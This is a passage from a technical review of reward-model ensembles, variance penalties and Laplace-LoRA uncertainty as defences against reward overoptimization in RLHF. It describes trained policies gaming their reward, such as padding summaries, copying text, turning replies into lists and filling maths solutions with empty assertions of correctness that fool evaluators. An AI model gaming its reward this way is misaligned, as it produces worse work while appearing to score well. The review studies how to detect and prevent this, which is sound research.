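The ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning, where worst-case and variance-penalized scoring reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it under both rules, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that large clearly reduced the final gold reward. Mean scoring did best with a coefficient of 0.01 on clean labels, but with noisy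 labels it needed 0.1, ten times the coefficient the other two rules needed.

The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped, and a run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a coefficient of 0.01 stayed stable. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually made little difference. The ensembles also helped at every proxy size and amount of training data the team tried, so their benefit adds to that of a larger proxy or more data.

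An ensemble can help partly because developers can't tell in advance which of several reward models will overoptimize. Of the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, although some with lower losses did. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization.

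The cautious rules removed some faults from sample answers but not others. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model repeatedly called Seattle–Tacoma a "major hub". The variance-penalized policy wrote a tidier answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Small reward models trained on general preferences may all miss such a mistake, and then there is no disagreement to penalize.

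### A better average or useful uncertainty

Averaging an ensemble's scores can by itself improve on a single reward model, so testing whether the variance penalty helps requires comparing it with mean scoring over the same ensemble members.

Coste and colleagues report each rule's win rate, which is how often its final response had a higher gold reward than the final response of a policy optimized against a single ensemble member. The table shows the win rates for noisy labels and $\lambda = 0.5$. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

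| Optimization | Proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement came from averaging the reward models, and the penalty added at most 3.6 points. Under PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, more than half of the total improvement. The PPO figures have a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across the five single models, so their size is uncertain.

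The difference may arise because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards text on which the members disagree. The variances support this explanation. During PPO with mean scoring, the variance across members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a penalty of only $\lambda = 0.1$, it rose by about 20%. The gold reward is the evidence that the responses were better. Lower variance alone doesn't prove this, because any policy trained to avoid disagreement will tend to show less of it.

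If ensemble disagreement grows as a policy moves away from its starting point, penalizing it works partly like a stronger KL penalty, which could explain any advantage over mean scoring. Tuning the KL coefficient separately for each scoring rule reduces this problem, and Coste and colleagues did so in their main PPO comparison. A stricter control would replace each response's variance with the average variance at the same distance from the starting policy. If this worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on which particular responses the members disagreed about.

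Banerjee and colleagues used ten reward models to compute an average reward and a variance for each response. To isolate the effect of the variance, they trained two groups of 80 GPT-2 policies on the same average reward. One group had an ordinary KL penalty. For the other, they multiplied the KL term by the variance, which penalized policies more for favouring responses on which the reward models disagreed. When a separate reward model based on Llama 3 scored the policies, the final rewards of the variance-aware group varied less from run to run.

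However, the two groups probably also differed in the strength of their KL penalties. The ordinary KL term had a weight of 1, while the ensemble's score variances in the earlier RewardBench table had medians of about 4 to 5. If the variances in training were similar, the variance-aware policies had a KL penalty several times as strong. That would keep them close to the starting policy, and therefore to one another, even if the variances carried no information about individual responses. A third group with a constant weight equal to the average variance would show how much of the effect came from the stronger penalty alone.

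Afrin and Shihab used school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so their test didn't need a gold model. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five public reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, the worst-case and uncertainty-penalized rules each selected a correct answer 13 times, the mean 12 times, and the best single model 9 times. Using all five models instead of one improved the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test supports averaging, but a difference of one problem is almost no evidence about the effect of the penalty. The test was also unlikely to detect an effect, because only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32.

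Engineers use the same kind of penalty outside language models. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that chooses ranked lists of items and scores each list by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. According to the paper, its comparison with a single reward model doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Cheaper ensembles

Memory is a constraint in reinforcement learning because the reward models have to fit alongside the policy. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs, each with three members and based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Three separate models have about 21 billion parameters in total. Three output layers on one shared backbone add only about 12,000 parameters to a single model. In the third design, each member has its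 own LoRA adapter as well as its own output layer.

Training only the adapters and output layers worked poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. So the team first trained the whole backbone with three output layers on one comparison dataset, then trained the adapters and output layers on another. To evaluate the resulting policies, they had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of a GPT-3 model. Every ensemble beat a single reward model. In best-of-n, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three separate models. It also did best under PPO, where the team could not run the separate models.

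Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made no significant difference compared with using the mean alone, so the improvement in these experiments seems to have come from the better average. The best-of-n test used at most 200 responses per prompt, or about 4.3 nats, which is much less optimization pressure than Coste and colleagues applied, so there may have been fewer badly overrated responses to penalize.

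Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, also found that a shared backbone can replace separate models. They combined three output layers with worst-case scoring, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. After long PPO training, the shared model's gold reward, averaged over three runs, was about the same as that of three separate models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

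The experiment doesn't isolate the value of disagreement because both ensembles used worst-case scoring and no run used their average. Ahmed and colleagues also found that probabilities based on the lowest scores were too cautious. When these probabilities were high, the model was right more often than they implied. Cautious scores may still be useful for optimization even when they are inaccurate as probabilities.

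Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make adapters disagree more. They stack one of the two matrices from each of five members' adapters and add a training term that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values). For a fixed size of the weights, this norm is largest when the rows point in unrelated directions. However, members with different weights can still give similar scores. The comparison loss also uses only the members' average reward, so the data don't directly limit how much individual members disagree. This makes it harder to interpret the size of their disagreement as a posterior standard deviation.

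In a summarization experiment, Zhai and colleagues used reward models with about 350 million parameters, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The disagreement of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, then levelled off. It was therefore barely higher for overoptimized responses far from the starting point than for good responses at moderate distances. In the more diverse ensemble, disagreement rose steadily throughout.

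Zhai and colleagues then trained policies on the diverse ensemble's average reward, with and without a penalty on its standard deviation. The policies clearly overoptimized without the penalty. Adding it lowered the proxy reward but raised the gold reward, and overoptimization disappeared across four runs. This is good evidence for the penalty itself, because both conditions used the same ensemble members and the same average. As with PPO in the 2023 experiment, though, some of the effect could come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point. They also warn that the penalty may be too cautious about good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

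The study's question-answering experiment is less informative about uncertainty because it compares the penalized ensemble with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the averaging and the penalty both change at once. The gold model was also smaller than the proxies (3 billion parameters versus 7 billion), although it had more training data.

Zhai and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.48 to 0.52 for all their reward models, with slightly lower values for the ensembles. These errors are a poor measure of calibration in the usual sense. A model that is right 70% of the time and always completely confident would have an error of only 0.3. The calculation rescales the rewards so that the largest difference in the test set corresponds to a 99% probability, which leaves typical pairs much closer to 50%. It then bins pairs by the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's,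 so almost every bin contains only correct or only incorrect predictions. In such a bin, the gap between accuracy and predicted probability mostly reflects how far the probability is from certainty.

### Repeated rounds of training

In all these experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help in that case. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied this retraining setting in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

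They ran four rounds with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models based on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, they collected new comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. The ensemble consisted of one reward model from each round so far, so it had four members in the last round. Most results are averages over eight runs.

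In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every method that combined data or reward models and restarted from the original policy kept the gold reward positive even at high KL. But averaging the four reward models was not significantly better than using only the newest. Training one new reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best.

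Unlike in the 2023 experiment, each member of the ensemble was trained on responses from a different policy, and only the newest was trained on comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Disagreement between members may therefore largely reflect differences in their training data. The older members score the current policy's responses without having been trained on any, so averaging their scores with the newest member's can add errors as well as cancel them. By contrast, a single model trained on the pooled data learns from all the comparisons.

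However, the results depended on the size of the reward model. With a 160-million-parameter backbone, mean and worst-case scoring gained more than the other methods and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. Pooling lengthens reward-model training in each round, while an ensemble requires running every earlier reward model during policy optimization.

Wolf and colleagues did not test a variance penalty or an ensemble of several members trained on the pooled data. The latter would be the closest counterpart to the 2023 ensembles. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method they used.

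## Ensembles that share a pretrained model

Nearly all the ensembles described so far consist of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained language model. If that model has a fault that affects scoring, every member can inherit it, and the members then agree on the wrong score. Gleave and Irving suspected this when they found only a weak link between variance and error. In "Helping or Herding?", Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining several models from scratch. Ensembles built on different pretrained models withstood optimization better than ensembles built on one, but their members still shared errors, and optimization amplified those errors.

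### Twenty-five reward models per task

The backbones were Google's T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, the team pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble consists of five reward models from the same backbone, while a pretraining ensemble consists of five from different backbones.

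In two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a digital assistant, the reward models learned from human comparisons. In the third, summarizing news articles, they learned to judge whether a text supports a statement, and their reward measured whether the article supported the summary.

To judge the policies, the team fine-tuned a larger T5 model that none of them had trained against. It was right on 79.5% of held-out Reddit comparisons, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. Because this evaluator learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, it could share their errors. So for the largest reward models, the team also prompted Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen the comparisons, to choose between responses from the optimized policy and the starting policy. It judged each pair in both orders, eight times per order.

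### Agreement before and after optimization

The seeds hardly affected accuracy on held-out data, where the standard deviation across the 25 reward models was at most 1.2 percentage points for every task and size. The models differed more on responses picked by best-of-n. The table shows the average gain in reward when one reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, compared with picking one at random. The columns give the gain as scored by that model, by others from the same backbone, and by models from different backbones.

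| Size | Model that picked | Same backbone | Different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At 3 billion parameters, scores from models with the same backbone showed 89% of the gain, and scores from models with different backbones showed 76%. These shares were almost identical when the model picked from only two summaries. This is expected if the scores are roughly normally distributed and equally variable, in which case each share equals the correlation between two models' scores for the same prompt. If so, about 11% of the variance in a model's scores depends on the fine-tuning seed and another 13% on the pretraining seed. The remaining 76% is common to all 25 models and includes both correct judgments and shared errors, which the scores alone can't separate.

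By the same calculation, reward models that shared a backbone and differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed 27% as much as models with different backbones at 220 million parameters, 29% as much at 770 million and 47% as much at 3 billion. The larger models therefore depended less on different pretraining seeds for diversity, but sharing a backbone removed more than half of the disagreement even at 3 billion parameters.

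The reward models differed more visibly in their choices than in their scores. When choosing from 64 summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not. Two random choices would match 1.6% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how well the reward models agreed during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, so optimization moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. The correlation was also lower between models with different backbones than between models that shared one, so a pretraining ensemble captured more of that disagreement.

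### Results with both kinds of optimization

In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger T5 evaluator rated the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% for a pretraining ensemble. These ensembles averaged five scores, and more cautious scoring rules usually made little difference. A pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0%, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model. For assistant replies, with 32 candidates and the largest reward models, the win rates were 77.9% for a single model, 80.5% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 81.6% for a pretraining ensemble.

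PaLM 2's judgments also favored both kinds of ensemble over single models. They showed a significant advantage for different backbones on Reddit summaries but not on assistant replies.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The table shows the T5 evaluator's average reward for Reddit summaries from policies trained against the average of five scores, at two KL penalty strengths.

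| Size | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty lowered the evaluator's reward for every method, but least for the pretraining ensemble. With the middle size, it lowered the reward for single models and fine-tuning ensembles but raised it for the pretraining ensemble. At the largest size, the two ensembles did equally well when scored by the mean, but the pretraining ensemble led 2.43 to 2.21 when scored by the median at the weaker penalty. Comparing methods at the same penalty coefficient is inexact because they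 can end up at different KL divergences. When reward was plotted against KL, pretraining ensembles did better on both tasks with human comparisons.

PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator. Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell at high KL in cases where the T5 evaluator's reward did not, probably because the T5 evaluator had learned some of the proxy's errors from the same comparisons. A gold model trained on the proxy's data can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

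On news summaries, ensembles helped only a little, and varying the pretraining seed added almost no further benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that very short summaries could score well with every reward model on this task.

### Errors that every member shared

Using the 770-million-parameter reward models, the team found five features that became far more common during reinforcement learning than they were in the training data. Each appeared whether the policy trained against one member or the whole pretraining ensemble.

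- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data had a list format. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's were much longer than either the preferred or the rejected ones.
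- Reddit summaries also copied more. The longest passage shared with the original post doubled, although the human data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

Optimization favours any feature that raises the reward for as long as the reward keeps rising, so it can turn a slight tendency into a dominant one. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the ensembles fail to prevent this because of how they extrapolate. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small changes in weights alter the ranking. Far beyond the training data, all members may continue the same trend and assign high scores with little disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout could fail in the same way, since the spread of its predictions doesn't depend directly on distance from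 the data either.

### Why disagreement misses a shared error

In the earlier split of each member's error into a shared and an individual part, disagreement measured only the individual part. How much it misses depends on the correlation between the members' errors. Suppose each of $M$ members has an error with mean 0 and variance 1, after removing the arbitrary constants, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The shared part then has variance $\rho$ and each individual part has variance $1-\rho$. Averaging reduces only the individual part, so the average error $\bar e$ and the sample variance $v$ of the members' scores satisfy

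$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v] = 1 - \rho.$$

For five members, the two quantities move in opposite directions as the correlation rises:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the average | Expected sample variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With 5 members and $\rho = 0.8$, the average has an error variance of 0.84, but the expected sample variance of the members' predictions is 0.20, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval of $1.96 \times 0.45$ on either side of the average covers the true reward about 66% of the time instead of 95%. Increasing the ensemble to 100 members lowers the error variance only to 0.802 and leaves the expected sample variance at 0.20.

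If the correlation were 0.8 on every response, a developer could multiply the ensemble's variance by 4.2 to correct its size. But the correlation may differ between responses. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.2 on one response and 0.8 on another, the ensemble's variance is four times as large for the first response, although the error variance of its average is less than half as large. Multiplying both variances by the same constant would leave the two responses ranked in the wrong order.

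Selecting the response with the highest average score makes matters worse. If errors are normally distributed with equal variances and correlations, the average error and the sample variance are statistically independent, so picking responses whose average is too high doesn't pick responses with more disagreement. Among 100 equally good responses with errors independent across responses and $\rho = 0.8$, the one with the highest average score is overrated by about 2.3, yet its expected sample variance is still 0.20. With uncorrelated members, it would be overrated by about 1.1. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for such errors, best-of-n overrates the chosen response by at most $\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)\log n}$ on average. Lower correlation between members therefore reduces overoptimization by reducing the variance of the average error, even if the sample variance isn't used.

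### Errors from the backbone and from the comparisons

Ensemble members can share errors from several sources, and varying one source across members can expose only the errors that come from it. As an invented example, suppose that each member of a five-member ensemble has an error variance of 1, made up of four independent parts: 0.15 from the fine-tuning seed, 0.25 from the pretraining seed, 0.20 from the model family (its architecture and pretraining corpus) and 0.40 from the preference data.

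| What differs between members | Correlation | Expected sample variance | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Also the pretraining seed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Also the model family | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Adding more backbones cannot bring the error variance below 0.40 in this example, because every member learned the same mistakes from the same comparisons. If raters reward confident wording without checking the facts, an accurate model of their choices will also score confident wording highly, whatever its backbone.

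The five faults in the 2023 experiment probably have different origins. The human comparisons showed at least a slight preference for long summaries and copied text, which the reward models extended too far. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so raters had no obvious overall preference for them. The reward models' bias toward lists may come from something that accompanies lists, such as thoroughness, or from the web corpus on which all five backbones trained. New pretraining seeds drew different samples from that corpus, but they can't remove a bias that runs through all of it. The reward models may have been right about the accuracy of short news summaries, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article. But nothing rewarded summaries for being informative, and even perfect estimates of accuracy would not change that.

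Ensemble members can share almost all their parameters. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the ten output layers had 20,480 trainable parameters in total and shared a frozen backbone with about 2 billion. If that backbone's features don't distinguish a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, none of the ten layers can score them differently.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found direct evidence that errors, or at least preferences, come from the backbone. They had each of ten public reward models score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and freedom. The underlying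 language models had the same biases before any reward training.

The team then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Two public models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training included a term that preserves the backbone's language abilities.

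These scores don't establish whether "love" or "freedom" is the better answer. But models trained on the same human choices should agree if those choices determine the answer, so the remaining difference reflects uncertainty that an ensemble should capture. It would appear as disagreement in an ensemble of Gemma and Llama models, but not in one with five Gemma-based members. The test used mostly one-word answers, and the effect could be smaller on the long responses that reward models usually score.

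Similarly, the remedy for errors in the preference data is to vary the comparisons used to train each member. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models trained on different data splits or seeds to detect unfamiliar responses. Random splits give members different examples, but all the examples come from the same raters following the same instructions, so a habit of those raters appears in every split. To expose it, the members would need comparisons from other raters or comparisons collected under different instructions.

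### Tests with different model families

Mixing model families changes the architecture, developer and pretraining corpus at once, but evidence from other kinds of AI evaluation suggests that the models' errors remain substantially correlated. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some questions are harder for every model, which raises both figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also finds more agreement between models with the same developer or architecture, and more among accurate models. Errors may therefore be more correlated in ensembles of today's stronger models than in ensembles of the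 small T5 models of 2023.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models used as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average error correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. By the formulas above, averaging the three would reduce the error variance by only 15%. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong together, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

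None of these studies optimized a policy against the models, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

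The team then averaged the judgments of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning. Including the correct answer in just 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse. This fits the earlier proof that finding a shared error requires outside evidence.

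The experiment gives reason for caution about averaging across model families, but it doesn't test a disagreement penalty. Its evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, and all four received the same kind of question. One was the policy itself, which changed during training. An ensemble of trained reward models from four families might stay reliable for longer.

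*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result from using agreement among different models to select training data for mathematics. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem and was then fine-tuned on those whose final answer matched the models' consensus. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 when solutions were filtered using the correct answers. Filtering by the most common answer among the policy's own attempts gained only 1.5 points, since repeated attempts by one model tend to repeat its mistakes. Filtering solutions applies much less optimization pressure than long reinforcement learning, and a numerical answer leaves less room for persuasive wording. Models from different families can therefore supply useful independent information, even if they don't prevent overoptimization under sustained pressure.

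A reference model's own mistakes can inflate the measured correlation between reward models. Afrin and Shihab propose avoiding this by using two references whose errors are unrelated. They measure each member's error against both references and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements, in which the references' errors cancel on average. In simulations, this recovered the correct variance to within 0.002. However, two language models are unlikely to have unrelated errors on real text, so a program that checks answers would be a better second reference where one exists.

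### Making the members more different

Pretraining several backbones is too expensive for most developers, so it matters how early the members need to separate. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this for small language models that predict text one byte at a time. Two models trained together up to a branching point and then continued with the remaining data in different orders. If they shared a fraction $f$ of their training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with two fully independent models, was roughly

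$$0.86\, f^{0.45}.$$

Separating the models halfway through training loses about 63% of their disagreement, and separating them for only the last tenth loses an estimated 82%. When models separated after 62.5% of training, pairs that differed only in their LoRA adapters disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as pairs that continued training all their weights. Raising the adapters' rank increased the disagreement, but even with very large adapters it stayed below half.

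The formula doesn't apply directly to reward models, because they switch from predicting text to predicting preferences when they separate. But it agrees in direction with the T5 experiment, where changing only the fine-tuning seed produced 27% to 47% as much disagreement as changing the backbone. It also suggests that developers could compromise by branching a backbone early in pretraining, which would save part of the cost.

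Disagreement between training runs reveals only part of the error, even when the runs are fully independent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared disagreement with the total error that a better model could remove, in several public families of language models. Disagreement fell more slowly than the rest of the error as models grew, so its share increased. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, that share would still be only about 17% to 33%, depending on the family. It corresponds roughly to $1-\rho$ in the earlier formula, which implies correlations of about 0.67 to 0.83. The estimates depend on an assumed loss that no model can beat, and they are for next-word prediction, where all members learn from similar text.

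The remaining disagreement still explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error between contexts for the largest models in four public families, with error measured against a stronger model. The uncertainty of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. This supports the suspicion that ensembles with more independent members detect errors better, although the evidence comes from a task other than scoring responses.

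One can also train the members to disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one model in each pair for making different predictions from the other. With their way of combining predictions,

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{disagreement}.$$

The strongest reward for disagreement tested increased disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 across four model sizes, but it also made the members' own predictions worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the ensemble. Independently trained pairs still disagreed more and had a lower loss. This is evidence against forcing diversity to improve predictions, but it doesn't show whether the added disagreement was larger where the ensemble was wrong, which is what an uncertainty estimate needs.

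Zhai and colleagues avoided such a loss of accuracy in their diverse LoRA ensemble, whose training term pushes the adapters' weights apart without directly constraining their predictions. With the term, accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed at 69.7% for the smaller reward model and rose from 71.0% to 72.0% for the larger one. This may be because the adapters can differ in directions that hardly affect the training pairs, so the members still fit the data but extrapolate differently. Osband and colleagues use a similar principle when they add a random untrained network to each ensemble member.

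Disagreement among ensemble members mainly signals that a response is unfamiliar. It could flag a summary twice as long as any in the training data, but it is less likely to flag a list, since thousands of ordinary replies already had that format. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the training comparisons. Those methods would have the same difficulty with a familiar feature that every reward model overrates.

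## Laplace approximation over adapter weights

A Laplace approximation comes closer than an ensemble to measuring distance from the training comparisons, because its variance is largest when a response's score depends on weights that the comparisons left undetermined. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applied the method to a reward model's LoRA adapters and penalized responses with high variance. In best-of-n sampling, the penalty reduced overoptimization for a single reward model and further improved an ensemble. The paper used only one small proxy reward model and didn't measure whether the variance was higher where the reward was wrong.

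### Building the posterior after training

The method, Laplace-LoRA, comes from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023). A LoRA adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so a layer with input $a$ has the output

$$h = W_0 a + BAa.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $A$ and $B$ together have about 66,000 weights at rank 8, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the adapters have about 6 million weights in total.

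A Hessian over 6 million weights would still have 36 trillion entries, so the method uses Kronecker factorization and treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers. One factor describes how a layer's inputs vary across the training data, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary. For $A$, which has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, the first factor is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, as large as $W_0$, so storing it would cancel the memory savings of LoRA. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only its ten strongest directions. They add each new vector as an extra column, then use a singular value decomposition to reduce the matrix to ten columns again.

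Write the factored curvature for one adapter matrix as $UU^\top$. With a rank of 8 and ten stored directions, $U$ has 80 columns. If $\gamma^2$ is the prior variance and $g$ is the gradient of a new response's reward with respect to these weights, the variance of the reward is

$$v = \gamma^2\|g\|^2 - \gamma^4\, g^\top U\,(I + \gamma^2 U^\top U)^{-1}\,U^\top g,$$

summed over all adapter matrices. The first term is the variance before any comparisons, and the second is the reduction due to the comparisons. That reduction applies in at most 80 directions of a weight space with 32,768 dimensions. In every other direction, the weights keep their full prior variance.

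Most of the stated uncertainty can therefore come from the prior, even for a fairly ordinary response. The posterior variance in a direction with curvature $f$ is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2 f)$. Suppose $\gamma^2 = 1$, with $f = 99$ in each direction that the data constrain and $f = 0$ in the others. The variances are then 0.01 and 1. If 90% of a response's squared gradient norm lies in the constrained directions, $v$ is $0.109\,\|g\|^2$, and the remaining 10% contributes more than nine-tenths of it. If the gradient lies entirely outside the constrained directions, $v$ is about nine times as large.

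The prior variance $\gamma^2$ is thus an important choice. Yang and colleagues either minimize the loss on a validation set or maximize the marginal likelihood, which needs only the training data. With the trained weights $\theta^*$ held fixed, setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood to zero gives

$$\gamma^2 = \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{f_j}{f_j + 1/\gamma^2}.$$

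Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions the data determine, since a direction with high curvature adds almost 1 and a flat one adds 0. If the squared length of the trained weights is 50 and the data determine 1,000 directions, $\gamma^2$ is 0.05. This value sets the uncertainty about unfamiliar text, although it depends only on the training data and the size of the adapter weights. LoRA normally starts $A$ at random values, so part of that size may come from initialization.

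Both papers also train the adapters without weight decay, so *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapters, describes the starting point as the maximum-likelihood weights. The Laplace formula assumes that the starting point is the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior. The maximum-likelihood weights are not exactly at that peak, but the difference should be small if the prior is wide.

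### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the method on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and measured calibration on other subjects. The table gives the expected calibration error when they set the prior from the training data alone.

| Method | Harder science | Computer science | Law | Health |
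|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 22.2% | 34.2% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 21.4% | 33.7% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 18.5% | 30.4% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| Laplace, output layer only | 21.3% | 30.3% | 33.6% | 33.5% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 8.8% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 17.9% |

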